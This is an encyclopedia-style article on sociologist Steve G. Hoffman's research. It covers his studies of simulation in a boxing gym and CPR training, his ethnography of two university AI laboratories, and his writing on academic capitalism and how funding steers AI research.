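# Steve G. Hoffman, sociologist of artificial intelligence research

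## Career and the early studies of simulation

Steve G. Hoffman is an associate professor of sociology at the University of Toronto. He studies how people produce knowledge, and much of his work concerns the people who build artificial intelligence. From 2004 to 2007 he observed two university AI laboratories, and he has since written about how money, rivalry and prediction shape research in the field. His work helps explain why AI researchers pursue some problems and drop others. The reasons include what funders want, what neighboring laboratories are doing and what colleagues count as a working system, which researchers seldom discuss in their technical papers.

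Hoffman took his doctorate at Northwestern University. He was still a candidate in October 2007, and the sociology department's list, *NU Sociology Dissertations* (2018), dates his dissertation, "Reality Control: Managing Ambiguity and Precision in Artificial Intelligence Science", to 2009. He then went to the University at Buffalo. By July 2017 he was an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, whose staff page, *Steve Hoffman*, now lists him as associate professor. He has also published in *Law and Society Review*. As a student, he ran a side project on how working-class Republicans make political choices, and he later worked with Paul Durlak to compare how American and German energy policy changed after the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear disaster.

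In the acknowledgements to *Thinking Science with Thinking Machines* (2015), Hoffman calls the sociologists Carol Heimer and Arthur Stinchcombe his "intellectual mentors". Heimer taught at Northwestern from 1983 to 2022 and, according to Heimer's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), wrote on insurance, risk and law, and with Stinchcombe on the management of Norwegian offshore oil. Offshore drilling was then too new for anyone to have an accident record from which to estimate the risks, and Heimer described how organisations used laboratory experiments and computer simulations to substitute for the missing experience. Their influence shows in Hoffman's *Simulation as a Social Process in Organizations* (2007), which takes up the point that people simulate where direct experience is scarce, costly or forbidden.

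Hoffman's field is science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technology. His main method is ethnography, the long first-hand observation of a group, usually combined with interviews and documents. Hoffman retells a study by Lucy Suchman that illustrates what this approach can find. Suchman observed AI scientists who regarded everyday human interaction as trivial to their work. They built this attitude into their systems, which treated a person's plan as fully determining what the person would do next. One result was a prototype help system for an office photocopier that frustrated its users, sometimes comically. Observing the laboratory made it possible to connect this failure with the designers' idea of what people are like, whereas a purely technical account could have recorded only the failure itself.

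### The boxing gym

Hoffman developed his first theory in *How to Punch Someone and Stay Friends* (2006), an ethnography of "Harlien's Gym", his pseudonym for a city-funded boxing programme in Chicago. The members were mostly African-American boys aged 9 to 17, about a dozen of whom came regularly. Hoffman took notes for 18 months and travelled with the team to tournaments. Early on, the head coach, whom he calls Al Levin, asked him to help with training, so he observed the gym as a licensed assistant coach.

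Hoffman criticized the French writer Jean Baudrillard, who held that contemporary culture has blurred simulation and reality until no one can tell them apart. He objected that Baudrillard never looked at how people use simulations in everyday life. Boxers easily distinguish a punch in practice from one in what they call a "real fight", although the two might look identical to an outsider, and they punish people who ignore the difference.

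From the gym and from earlier research on training, Hoffman derives five qualities of simulation as something that groups do:

- Everyday ontology. Ontology is the study of what exists; Hoffman means the working distinctions that people draw between the real and the not quite real. Members of a group agree that some repeatable activity approximates another activity that is more real.
- Playfulness. People can try out skills and social roles that may or may not prove valuable later.
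- Risk and consequence reduction. The group suspends or limits the physical, psychological and social costs of failing.
- Constrained innovation. People can experiment, but only within the simplified version of reality that the simulation offers them.
- Transportability. A simulation depends less on a particular place than the real thing does. Al could warm up a fighter on a pair of padded mitts in a locker room, a hotel room or a car park.

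The gym arranged its simulations in a sequence, which Hoffman calls the air, leather and flesh phases. Newcomers punched only air, in front of mirrors at the edge of the room. In the leather phase, they hit heavy bags and mitts worn by a coach, who called out combinations and mimicked an opponent's replies. Boxers usually spent three or four months at this stage, and some spent more than a year, before Al let them spar with another person in the ring. Hoffman accidentally broke the sequence when he let a boy named Mark hit a heavy bag on his second day. Al stopped it at once and told the boy that he had to earn the right. The bag posed no danger to Mark, and within a week he was hitting the same one with permission. The reprimand makes sense if Al wanted the boy to treat hitting the bag as a stand-in for something more serious.

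Nobody at Harlien's gym practised the match-day procedures, in which officials weighed the boxers and inspected their record books and a doctor examined them. This omission fits Hoffman's general claim that people simulate the risky and unpredictable parts of an event, and that they build more elaborate simulations when the risk and consequences are greater.

Sparring is the simulation closest to a match, yet Hoffman found that skilled boxers regularly performed below their ability in it. Before one session, Al told a boy named Harold, the better boxer, to go easy on his partner and even let him land some body shots. When Reginald boasted that he had beaten his friend Lamar in sparring, Al kept the two apart for the month before the city championships, on the grounds that nobody is supposed to win or lose in practice.

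Competitive boxing rewards only individual wins, but even ambitious boxers had reasons to hold back in sparring. A boxer cannot spar alone, and partners who get hurt or humiliated stop coming. Economists and sociologists call this a public-good problem, because everyone benefits from a supply of willing partners while each boxer has a reason to fight in ways that drive them away. At Harlien's, the coach controlled what boxers wanted most, sparring time and his own attention, and he gave more of both to those who worked well with others. Calling a session "just practice" also took the shame out of a weak round. A boxer who visibly held back lost no standing, because his teammates were left to imagine his full ability and his results in competition gave evidence of it.

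Hoffman uses this to amend Daniel Chambliss's well-known theory, based on a study of Olympic-class swimmers, that excellence comes from making every detail of a winning performance routine. In that theory, the best practice no longer differs from competition. Hoffman replies that this works for swimmers because they race a clock and don't need a partner to hit. Where people depend on each other and can injure each other, he argues, practice has to differ from the event, and its value depends on how robust the simplified model is and how well people can switch between the two sets of rules. In boxing, someone who cannot make this switch, and so excels in practice but struggles in real matches, is called a "gym fighter".

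The study explains very well how a gym keeps its members, but it explains less well how a gym produces winners. Hoffman does not compare the records of boxers who held back with those of boxers who did not. The most vivid example of a boxer who refused to hold back is Rasheem, a 16-year-old who had already won several city and state tournaments. He punished weaker partners, got less and less of Al's attention, and stopped coming regularly after a year. Al later said that another boy had always been better, though a sceptical reader may attribute this to the quarrel. Hoffman acknowledges that his observations lean towards the coach's side. However, Loïc Wacquant described much the same etiquette at an adult gym, so the pattern is probably not peculiar to one protective coach.

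### Eight types of simulation

Near the end of the boxing article, Hoffman mentions laboratories that build computer simulations of ecosystems, mind and intelligence. Boxers use simulation as a means to an end, but for these laboratories it is also the product. A theory that covers both needs a wider definition, which Hoffman supplied a year later. He defined a simulation as a direct approximation of a specific reality or goal through a simplified model, which people use to prepare for something, produce knowledge or entertain. Because the approximation must be direct, shadowboxing counts as simulation but sit-ups do not, since they train a boxer for a fight without imitating any part of it.

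Simulations vary along three dimensions. The first is whether people take part physically, as in a fire drill, or virtually, as in a flight simulator. The second, which Hoffman calls the referential frame, is whether the simulation rehearses a future event or is "self-referential", meaning that it still imitates something but serves a purpose of its own. Civil War re-enactors, for example, imitate battles without preparing to fight in one. The third is perceived realism, or how accurately participants or observers think the simulation represents what it imitates. All three are matters of degree, but dividing each into two categories gives eight types.

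| Type | Interface | Frame | Perceived realism | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Virtual | Rehearsal | High | Realistic computer model of a nuclear explosion; violent video games, to their critics |
| II | Physical | Rehearsal | High | Battle exercises with live ammunition; competitive sparring |
| III | Virtual | Self-referential | High | Artificial life and some AI systems, to believers; violent video games, to gamers |
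| IV | Physical | Self-referential | High | "Authentic" Civil War re-enactments |
| V | Physical | Rehearsal | Low | Shadowboxing; fire drills |
| VI | Virtual | Rehearsal | Low | Early surgical simulators with no sense of touch |
| VII | Physical | Self-referential | Low | "Inauthentic" re-enactments; paintball |
| VIII | Virtual | Self-referential | Low | Artificial life and AI systems, to sceptics |

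Hoffman deliberately lists several examples twice in the grid, because the people involved often cannot agree on how realistic a simulation is. This is also his answer to the obvious objection that any such grid requires the analyst to decide how realistic a thing is. He wants to study the disagreement, and he expects trouble in an organisation where people place the same simulation in different boxes.

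His worked example is a class in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) that he attended with about two hundred other employees of the Chicago Park District. The instructors told everyone to put on latex gloves before practising on the dummies. An elderly man asked whether he should wear gloves at home if his wife had a heart attack. Others asked why they needed gloves for training, and one woman refused to wear them, pointing out that there was no blood. The instructors threatened to withhold her certificate, but she practised without gloves for the rest of the day and still received it.

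In the terms of the grid, both sides agreed that the class ought to belong to type II, a realistic physical rehearsal. The woman's objection amounted to saying that it was really type V. Once she had said so aloud, the instructors could not argue her back into believing in the exercise, so they appealed to procedure and authority, and when that failed they ignored her. Hoffman adds that several colleagues told him, during the class and in the days after it, that they doubted the training would help them in an emergency. The gloves had given a wider doubt something to attach itself to. (One could object that the woman may simply have disliked gloves. The colleagues' remarks are the better evidence that realism was the issue.)

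The classification of AI likewise depends on the observer. Believers place some AI systems in type III, which is virtual, self-referential and realistic, while sceptics place them in type VIII, which differs only in lacking realism. Hoffman calls this disagreement a long-standing problem of professional legitimacy for AI and for artificial life, the attempt to create lifelike organisms in software. Critics grant that the machines are complex but deny that they are smart or alive.

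The grid clarifies the quarrel by showing that the two camps can agree about how a program works and what it was built for and still disagree about whether it is intelligent. A more detailed technical description may therefore not bring them closer. The grid also helps explain why the argument lasts. Boxers eventually test their training against an opponent. Even the nuclear weapons scientists in Hoffman's survey of the field, who lost their physical tests in the 1990s, could compare their computer models with ageing data from earlier explosions. An AI system of type III or VIII is not a rehearsal for any particular event, so there is no date on which one camp has to concede. Researchers can compare the system with human intelligence, but people disagree about which parts of it a machine would have to match.

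The grid cannot show who is right about a system, because perceived realism measures what people think of it, and they can overestimate or underestimate how realistic it is. The frustrated users of Suchman's photocopier had learned something about the machine that a survey of its designers' opinions would not have revealed.

Hoffman defines realism as accurate representation, but a true believer may not think that the system represents anything. This further difficulty seems to me the more serious one for AI. Hoffman cites Stefan Helmreich's ethnography of artificial life researchers, who regarded their digital organisms as real life forms. The boxing article's definition requires the group itself to see the activity as an approximation of something more real, so those organisms would not count as simulations. Hoffman partly acknowledges the problem when he notes that people sometimes treat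 realism as a yes-or-no matter. Canadian soldiers on exercise, for example, say "no-duff" to signal that a message is real, as when someone has actually twisted an ankle. Much of the dispute about AI is over whether anyone is entitled to call it real in this yes-or-no sense, and a scale from less to more realistic does not capture that very well.

### From simulation to disaster

Hoffman returned to these questions in "The Practical Use of Other Realities: Taking Berger and Luckmann into the Wild", published in the journal *Cultural Sociology* in 2016. Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966) argued that people together build and maintain the world they take for granted. The book mattered to STS partly as a source of vocabulary. Collins (2016), a sociologist who studied gravitational-wave physicists, recalls that he already had enough theory when he began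 his research, and that the book's title gave him a name for his approach. Fifty years after its publication, opinions of the book were mixed. *Social Construction as Fantasy* (2016), in the same volume of the journal, judged several of its premises less plausible than they may have seemed in the early 1960s. Hoffman's University of Toronto Mississauga profile page, *Steve Hoffman*, describes his continuing effort to rethink social constructionism through cases that range from boxing practice to large exercises for major catastrophes.

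Hoffman's project "Managing the Unimaginable" studies disaster exercises through mainly ethnographic research on disaster managers in the Toronto area, funded by Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. He examines how these professionals produce knowledge about events that have not happened, and what part prediction and technology play in that. His interest in the subject goes back at least to the 2007 article, which mentions "Hurricane Pam", a simulation meant to help officials plan the evacuation of New Orleans if the levees failed. Unlike a boxing coach, who learns within weeks whether his simplifications were any good, a disaster manager may run exercises for a whole career without finding out, and meanwhile has to persuade colleagues that they are realistic enough to be worth their time.

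## Observing two university AI laboratories

The AI researchers whom Hoffman observed between 2004 and 2007 had a similar difficulty. They did not agree on what intelligence is or how to reproduce it in a machine, so they worked on smaller questions that their peers might accept as good enough. Hoffman's example is getting a program to recognise a wheelbarrow drawn in two slightly different ways. Researchers often disagreed about whether such work was science or merely engineering. His 2015 article, *Thinking Science with Thinking Machines*, is about this disagreement.

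Hoffman did the fieldwork in the computer science department of a private research university in the American Midwest. The university had recently placed near the top of the national rankings for royalty income, though it was not a technology school like MIT. Two of the department's research groups, a few doors apart, called themselves AI laboratories. Over three years he attended and recorded more than 200 meetings. He interviewed every member of both laboratories for one to four hours each, and interviewed them all again in the third year. He also collected over a thousand pages of papers, grant proposals, emails, chat messages and wiki posts.

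Hoffman had little technical training, which let him ask questions a specialist would have been embarrassed to ask. He made himself useful by correcting the grammar of draft papers. After about a year he had acquired what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, meaning he could follow the basic assumptions and algorithms and discuss them with the people who built the systems.

Hoffman uses pseudonyms for the laboratories, their projects and their members. Members' names begin with D in the Deep Reasoning Group and with C in the Clever Minds Lab. The Deep Reasoning Group worked on computers that reason by analogy. Its head, Derek, led two full-time research assistants and 15 to 20 doctoral students. Most of its money came from federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military.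 The Clever Minds Lab built software for finding and delivering information. Two professors, Charles and Cliff, ran it with 10 to 15 doctoral students. The professors cultivated relationships with telecommunications companies, advertisers, venture capitalists, the entertainment industry and the city government.

### An older quarrel

Part of the disagreement between the laboratories went back to the 1980s, when companies such as Boeing and Campbell's Soup invested heavily in expert systems. To build one, researchers drew out a specialist's working knowledge and programmed it into elaborate decision trees, hoping the program could assist or replace the specialist. But specialists cannot put everything they know into rules, and the systems scaled badly. By the early 1990s, industry had withdrawn most of its money.

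Charles and Cliff had trained in a more modest successor, case-based reasoning. Such a program starts with a general script for a task and draws on similar tasks to adapt the details to the case at hand. Its builders need only a superficial knowledge of the subject, so it costs less to make. Researchers in this area kept some of the industrial connections from the expert-systems years, but other academics doubted that these programs produced scientific knowledge.

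Donald, a staff researcher in the Deep Reasoning Group, had built both kinds of system for an industrial laboratory in the 1990s, work he called "AI-lite". He left it for a DARPA project on planning for the Air Force. He considered the project basic research, but DARPA's reviewers judged it too applied and stopped funding it. Derek, an old friend, then hired him. At a meeting of his new group, Donald compared it with the laboratory next door and said that his group did science "rather than build applications".

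Charles held nearly the opposite view, that academic AI became "hallucinatory" once researchers removed it from the places where people use technology. Both men wanted to do what they called real AI, but the Clever Minds Lab did not meet Donald's standard for it, nor did the Deep Reasoning Group meet Charles's.

### Essence or propaganda

Scholars had argued over the same boundary for decades. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for the US government, told President Truman in 1945 that new products are based on principles that only pure research discovers. Many later writers also looked for the difference in the knowledge itself. Hoffman's mentor Stinchcombe, for example, likened basic ideas to the load-bearing parts of a building, on which much else depends, rather than the electrical conduit, whose size matters to almost nothing else. The historian David Edgerton argued instead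 that the distinction had only ever been academic propaganda to maintain federal funding.

Hoffman rejects both positions. He finds no fixed property that makes research basic, since Donald and DARPA's reviewers could classify the same project in opposite ways. Against Edgerton, he points out that the classification had consequences, because it ended Donald's project. This reply is weaker than it looks, since propaganda also has consequences, and Edgerton thought its purpose was to move money. Hoffman's better evidence is that members of the Deep Reasoning Group used the distinction among themselves, with no funder present, to decide what to build and when to test it.

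His alternative is multiple ontology, the view that different practices produce different realities of a thing, not just different opinions about it. Annemarie Mol had used this approach to describe several versions of atherosclerosis, supposedly one disease, in a single hospital. Hoffman therefore does not define basic and applied science himself. He describes three repertoires, or stocks of arguments and routines, that the researchers used to draw the boundary between the two: partitioning, flipping and collapsing.

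### Keeping science apart from use

Researchers who partition treat basic and applied research as different kinds of work and give priority to basic research. Partitioning was the Deep Reasoning Group's main repertoire, and newcomers learned it informally. The group's model success was Cognitive Associates, a project to build digital assistants that learn by monitoring how their human partners make decisions. Derek told his team that DARPA wanted numbers, which would also help them publish. But he forbade them to write code just for demonstrations, and he refused to discuss measurement until the system was running.

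He preferred this order because a team that measures too early may confine itself to problems it already knows how to solve. A team that measures too late has had more time to write the answers into the program, so a correct answer is not evidence of intelligence.

Less than a year later, Derek decided to test the system on the Bennett Mechanical Comprehension Test, an aptitude test for human engineers. In one question, the test-taker sees two acrobats with balancing poles and must say which will balance more easily. A member of the group drew the scene in the system and entered the question as a formal query. The program searched its store of solved problems for a similar one, took from it the idea that pole length predicts balance, compared the two poles and concluded that the second acrobat was steadier. To stop anyone from preparing the answers, Derek kept a set of questions called Form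 T in a drawer in his office and said he had not looked at it himself.

The system answered 70 percent of the questions correctly, but only when the people entering them already knew the drawing interface well. Hoffman remarks that the score may have depended on how well the interface had trained its human users, a possibility that nobody in the laboratory discussed. This is a serious weakness in a test of machine reasoning, because a practised user might unintentionally draw each problem in the form the program handled best. The group still counted the project as a success because it had kept to its priorities and could publish the results as an experiment in well-known AI and cognitive science venues.

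The group came to treat Tutor Model, a project funded by the National Science Foundation, as a cautionary tale. Deborah, a graduate student, designed it to teach middle-school pupils to express chains of cause and effect in a formal language. When she presented her progress, Donald asked whether the project was a teaching tool or a study of design, and whether the pupils could still write the sentences without the software. Derek blamed the programming language behind the interface and the "rattier schools" where the team had tried the system. He said those problems had nothing to do with the laboratory's intellectual interests.

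Deborah disagreed, but she found it hard to say so in front of Derek and told Hoffman afterwards. She thought schools with many poor and minority pupils offered a harder test, which could strengthen the science. Her reasoning is sound up to a point, because if every intelligent being uses analogy, a theory of analogy should also apply in a badly equipped classroom. But it does not answer Donald's objection. If the pupils had learned nothing, the team could not have told whether to blame the theory, the software or the shortage of computers. Deborah finished her dissertation and published several papers from it, but the group abandoned Tutor Model.

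The Clever Minds Lab also partitioned, mainly where its research carried financial and legal risks. It did so through the TransferLab, a university incubator in a research park beside the campus, which handled patents, marketing and product design for systems that might sell. One such system was Follow Up, a program by the graduate student Curt that suggested further sources when someone borrowed a library book. Charles told visitors from a telecommunications company that the incubator allowed Curt to remain a student and Charles himself to remain a professor.

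The TransferLab had its own chief executive, programmers and development budgets. But Charles was also its director of research, and its two research assistants were students from his laboratory, including Curt. Hoffman argues that the arrangement protected students from direct pressure to make something saleable. Because Charles directed research in both places, however, this protection must have depended a good deal on his restraint.

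### Putting use first

Elsewhere, members of the Clever Minds Lab attacked the usual ranking of basic over applied research. In the flipping repertoire, researchers put use first and say that this produces better science. Charles argued that too many AI researchers imagine an answer and then build whatever will make it come out right. He preferred to build something, get it working and theorise afterwards, and he compared theory-first computer science to ignoring the physical world in the early days of physics. He took a "brittle" system, one that worked only under tightly controlled conditions, as a sign that the concepts behind it were flawed.

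He also thought reviewers penalised his laboratory for competence. When a proposal combined a strange idea with evidence that the laboratory could build it, reviewers called the proposal applied and asked for something riskier. Cliff sarcastically suggested adding more equations.

The argument about brittleness addresses the Deep Reasoning Group's greatest weakness, since Cognitive Associates needed practised users to reach its best score. It is less convincing as a general rule. A clumsy interface can make a system fail even if its central idea is correct, and a system can work well for reasons its builders do not understand. Charles once boasted over lunch that he could get the neighbours' systems "actually working" in a week, but Hoffman does not report that he tried.

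Hoffman's main example of collapsing, in which researchers drop the distinction altogether, is a demonstration of a program called Sleuth to the military contractor Northrop Grumman. Sleuth extracted words from a user's open documents and web pages and fetched related material without the user having to search. A visitor asked whether it was finished. Cole, the graduate student whose dissertation was based on it, replied that it was never finished in the way traditional AI projects are, and that "the theory comes after the deployment".

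Later another visitor, confused, asked whether the laboratory used artificial intelligence at all. After a short silence Cole called this a loaded question, and his colleagues chuckled. Cole explained that they used AI as a toolbox and learned from watching how people used the system. Hoffman thought that designing, releasing and studying the program had become one activity, with no line between basic research and application.

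The example does not separate the two repertoires very cleanly, because Charles was still putting theory and deployment in sequence when he reversed their order. His remarks about his career illustrate collapsing better. He said that he and Cliff had given up their "religion", case-based reasoning, to find God, and that God was "things that work". He wanted recruits with an instinct for what people do and need, and Hoffman notices that appealing to "instinct" ended any further explanation.

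The Clever Minds Lab thus used all three repertoires, although each contradicts the other two. Hoffman argues that its members would look deluded if the repertoires were competing descriptions of one reality, and that the repertoires make better sense as tools for directing work. His evidence is also consistent with a plainer explanation, that people chose the argument that suited the occasion. They separated science from commerce when they needed to settle who owned a product, and praised usefulness when they compared themselves with their neighbours. Multiple ontology does draw attention to the budgets, offices and tests that went with the arguments, but one can describe these without concluding that there was more than one reality.

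Hoffman also does not think that researchers can create whatever reality they describe. The Deep Reasoning Group needed DARPA's money far more than DARPA needed its systems, so Donald could not get his own classification accepted. Within the group, Deborah was in much the same position with Derek.

### What three years of access could show

Someone who read only the publications would probably have judged Tutor Model a success. Hoffman knew otherwise because he had attended the meeting and later heard what Deborah would not say there. His long access also let him hear members of each laboratory disparage the other, which they often did in meetings and interviews but never in the spaces both groups shared.

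The laboratories had different funders, specialities and heads, so the comparison cannot establish why they differed. Federal money may have encouraged the Deep Reasoning Group to partition, or Derek might have done so anyway. Hoffman selected moments when the boundary came up spontaneously, which makes the examples more natural, but he gives no count of how often members used each repertoire. The pseudonyms protect people such as Deborah, who criticised her supervisor. They also make the account hard to check, since Hoffman paraphrases even the published papers, and outsiders cannot find out what became of Sleuth. His later article on research strategy under academic capitalism, *Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge* (2017), also compares two laboratories. The earlier study did not include companies, but *Who and What Drives Algorithm Development* (2018) examined an early-stage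 start-up that was developing deep learning algorithms.

The fieldwork also predates the dominance of deep learning, in which researchers train large neural networks on data instead of entering knowledge by hand. Derek could choose which exam to test his system on and when. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) describes how benchmarks, shared tests for comparing systems, later gave the field clear signals of progress while discouraging exploration beyond making models larger. A laboratory head has much less freedom to choose tests and timing when rivals all report scores on the same benchmarks. The article also presents AI's recent success as a challenge to the belief that science needs basic, exploratory research to progress. Bush held that belief, and the partitioning repertoire depends on it.

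Engdahl's dissertation, *Pixels and Weights* (2025), gives some idea of what has changed inside laboratories. It is an ethnography of computer vision, the branch of AI concerned with images, based on 36 interviews and fieldwork at several sites, including a month in an American university laboratory. Engdahl does not cite Hoffman, and sets political economy aside, which leaves little room to ask how funders and markets affect what counts as science. Engdahl also differs from Hoffman in theory, working in the interactionist tradition, which starts from what people do together. The dissertation draws on Clarke and Star's reply to Mol that people with different perspectives already produce different things in practice, and can cooperate without agreeing.

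Even so, one of Derek's worries reappears in a meeting that Engdahl observed. A researcher asked whether an S-shaped movement in a generated animation came from the training data or whether the model had learned to produce it. The colleague presenting the animation answered that they had written the movement in by hand. Derek had hidden Form T in a drawer because he feared that people would suspect something similar. With a neural network the question is harder to settle, since researchers cannot tell from its millions of numerical settings why it produced a given result. They ran experiments and inspected images and graphs until they understood the model well enough to take the next step.

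Both ethnographers also noticed that researchers judged work through their choice of words. Members of the Deep Reasoning Group said "training" when they thought a computer was learning and reserved "coding" and "hacking" for rote procedure. In the laboratory that Engdahl visited, people called a technical shortcut a "hack" to belittle it and a "trick" to be neutral or approving. Engdahl first wondered whether this was a local habit, then heard the same words in talks at other laboratories and found them in published papers. Hoffman's study of two neighbouring laboratories includes no such check, so the quarrel over "real AI" may have been more local than his article suggests.

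## How funding steers AI research

Universities across the United States had been seeking commercial income for about 25 years when Hoffman began his fieldwork in 2004. In *Academic Capitalism* (2012), a two-page article for the magazine *Contexts*, he argued that several trends in the country since the late 1970s justify the term "academic capitalism". The term covers universities' direct and indirect market activity, including the sale and licensing of research.

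In their *Teaching & Learning Guide* (2012), Hoffman and two colleagues at Buffalo, Daniel Nickolai and Mary Nell Trautner, recommend Elizabeth Popp Berman's *Creating the Market University* as a history of the change. Berman covers patent law, biotechnology start-ups and the incubators universities set up with industry, and argues that government officials drove the change because they thought economic growth depended on turning inventions into products. The best-known reform, the Bayh–Dole Act of 1980, let universities own patents on inventions made with federal money. So the government, which paid for most of the Deep Reasoning Group's research, had also helped create the market in which the Clever Minds Lab looked for customers.

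The guide also lists a 1974 article by Larry Leslie and Gary Johnson on the older market for students. They asked how well a market model fitted higher education, after new laws had given students more say over which universities received federal money.

In *Can a Knowledge Sanctuary also be an Economic Engine?*, Nickolai, Hoffman and Trautner (2012) use the word marketization for practices that blur the boundary between knowledge-driven and profit-driven institutions. They find a dilemma in each of the university's main missions, though they don't treat every commercial activity as a loss, because the missions sometimes support one another. Researchers must decide how far to pursue revenue over more lasting knowledge. Teachers are expected to form democratic citizens while giving students a demonstrable return on their fees. The third mission is public service, and it is unclear whether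 a university can fulfill it while also driving economic growth.

Commercial influence on research can be hard to see because it can reach scientists who never meet a sponsor. Daniel Kleinman, whose study of a plant pathology laboratory at the University of Wisconsin is also on the guide's list, found few signs of it in conflicts of interest or in the scientists' daily decisions. But the field depended on the agrochemical industry for resources, and this dependence had shaped how the scientists judged whether a trial had succeeded.

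### Talking like a business

Hoffman's 2011 article in *Social Anthropology*, "The New Tools of the Science Trade", is a mostly descriptive account of the language that comes with this market activity. It sketches the main logics, vocabularies and kinds of capital involved. The anthropologists Cris Shore and George Marcus published comments on it, and Hoffman replied in "On the metaphors and losers of academic capitalism" (2011).

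As Hoffman presents the exchange, Shore wanted the analysis to go further and identify winners and losers. Shore and Marcus both pointed to differences between countries and institutions, and both disliked the category "old school", which Hoffman used for researchers who resist commercial language or adapt it to their traditional values. Marcus also found "interdisciplinary" an impoverished word for what critical anthropologists do, and suggested "third space".

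Hoffman conceded that "old school" expressed how self-described new-schoolers saw everyone else. He had taken the term from Jason Owen-Smith and Walter Powell, who interviewed 80 life scientists on two campuses and sorted them into old school, new school and hybrids such as "reluctant entrepreneurs". His article was about vocabularies, so adopting a loaded term from one side of the dispute was an awkward slip.

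Hoffman was less willing to give up the term "interdisciplinary", and he used Marcus's evidence to defend it. Marcus had described a crisis meeting at the Critical Theory Institute of the University of California, Irvine, where Hoffman had been an undergraduate. The members began to talk about branding, grants for digital communication projects and a course in business ethics, and they appealed to interdisciplinarity to justify asking deans for money. Hoffman replied that nobody saves a programme by telling a dean that it will enhance "third space" epistemology. In his words, "The vocabulary favoured by the administration is the current vocabulary of capital".

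The anecdote is good evidence that even critical theorists adopt the language when they need money, but weaker evidence that the language changes their research, because people can describe their work one way to a dean and carry on as before. Hoffman answers that the translating is itself work that pressure from above imposes on them. He also borrows the idea of "asymmetrical convergence" from Steven Vallas and Kleinman, who interviewed academic and commercial biotechnologists. They found that companies had adopted some academic habits and universities some commercial ones, but that the profit motive dominated in both.

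Hoffman declined to list the losers because he thought doing so would reduce institutional life to a contest between individuals. He preferred to ask what everyone might lose. One answer was exploratory research, which begins with what he calls a "hunting licence" rather than a road map to its conclusions. He granted that road maps are probably more efficient, but he thought they narrowed observational research, citing the ethnography that companies commission for marketing. His own fieldwork supports the point better, because he could hardly have told a funder in advance that a meeting about teaching software would turn into an argument about what science is.

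Researchers also need time for critical reflection, and short-term pressure for revenue takes it away. Perhaps the biggest loss, he wrote, was commitment to students, who were paying more for larger courses with fewer tenured teachers. He admitted that this lay far outside the article's scope. (The teaching guide includes a partial reply from Ronald Barnett, who suggests that students who behave like customers may hold universities to account and learn more as a result.)

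### Adventurous or consistent

In *Managing Ambiguities at the Edge of Knowledge*, Hoffman examines how the head of a laboratory decides what to work on next. Earlier studies of academic capitalism had focused more on how universities changed as institutions. Hoffman combines close observation of scientific practice, as in his earlier work, with research on how organisations make decisions.

Choosing between research projects is especially hard in AI. If researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, they cannot easily tell which project would bring them closer to it. A funder's preferences can then decide the choice when there is no clear scientific reason to prefer one project.

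Hoffman compares a laboratory that sought money through commercial schemes with one that looked to federal science agencies for it. The two match the Clever Minds Lab and the Deep Reasoning Group, respectively. He found that the industry-oriented laboratory could be highly adventurous, but its research programme was "thin and erratic" because it put commercialization first. The agency-oriented laboratory could pursue a "thick and consistent" set of projects, but in a strikingly myopic way.

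Hoffman's earlier article, from 2015, helps to show how each pattern might arise. It describes the Clever Minds Lab courting sponsors as different as venture capitalists and the city government. Such sponsors want different things and can lose interest at any time. A laboratory that follows them will try many ideas but often have to drop one before a second project can build on the first, which would make its research programme both adventurous and thin.

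The Deep Reasoning Group could keep studying reasoning by analogy and use one project's results in the next. Its members also used this focus to decide what to ignore, as when they dropped Tutor Model, which might have tested their theory under harder conditions. A funder who valued the group's consistency would have had little reason to object.

Hoffman expressly rejects nostalgia for federal funding, since the federally funded laboratory in his comparison had a serious fault of its own. He does not claim that the two laboratories' faults are equally bad, and one comparison could not establish that. But the faults are nearly opposite, which suggests another argument for mixed funding. A field with both kinds of laboratory has some people who stay with a problem and others who notice what the first group has overlooked. It loses that advantage if one source of money crowds out the other.

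### One project's rise

*A story of nimble knowledge production in an era of academic capitalism* (2021) examines how academics manage their research when commercial money is intermittent and fickle. Hoffman tells what he calls a true story about a single AI project, which began as a peripheral idea and over several years moved to the centre of a laboratory's commercial portfolio.

His answer is "nimble knowledge production", which has three features. The laboratory builds prototypes quickly to keep sunk costs low, meaning the money and effort it cannot recover if it abandons an idea. Its members search together for "real world problems" rather than "theoretical" ones. They also commit to a research problem nimbly, taking it seriously enough to work on it but remaining ready to change course.

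These habits make sense as a response to unreliable sponsors. A peripheral idea can survive in such a laboratory because it takes little work to try and nobody has to defend it as the group's main line of research. A working prototype gives researchers something to show a company, and the company has a reason to care if the prototype addresses a practical problem. The laboratory can move more people to the project if interest grows, and it loses only a few months' work if a sponsor leaves.

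Admiring terms for this kind of work in research policy include "innovative", "hybrid" and "mode 2", which means research that scientists carry out across disciplines and institutions, close to where people will use the results. Advocates praise it for taking science out of disciplinary silos, but Hoffman cautions that it can rely on fleeting attention to problems that are hard to fix quickly.

An early prototype may fail because the idea is bad, or because a good idea needs ten more years of work. A laboratory that wants to keep its losses small will treat the two cases alike, and so may abandon a good idea. Neural networks disappointed researchers for long periods before they came to dominate AI. A group that had judged them by a quick demonstration for a sponsor would probably have given up on them.

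The laboratory worked on the project in the story for several years, so nimbleness does not rule out persistence. But Hoffman's warning is about the prototypes a laboratory gives up. This project succeeded, and one success does not show how many others the laboratory gave up or whether any of them deserved more time.

### When companies lead the field

Hoffman observed university laboratories that wanted funding from companies. Companies now do much of the leading research themselves, and applying his findings to them goes beyond what he claimed.

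Industry's share of AI research depends on what one counts. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them without a university partner, and universities on their own made one. The research group Epoch AI selected the models, so the list is not complete, but a few doubtful entries could not explain so large a gap. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic research on AI.

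By contrast, universities produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11.5 percent. The number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. The decline may reflect secrecy as much as a loss of influence. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and other researchers can't cite a method that a company keeps secret.

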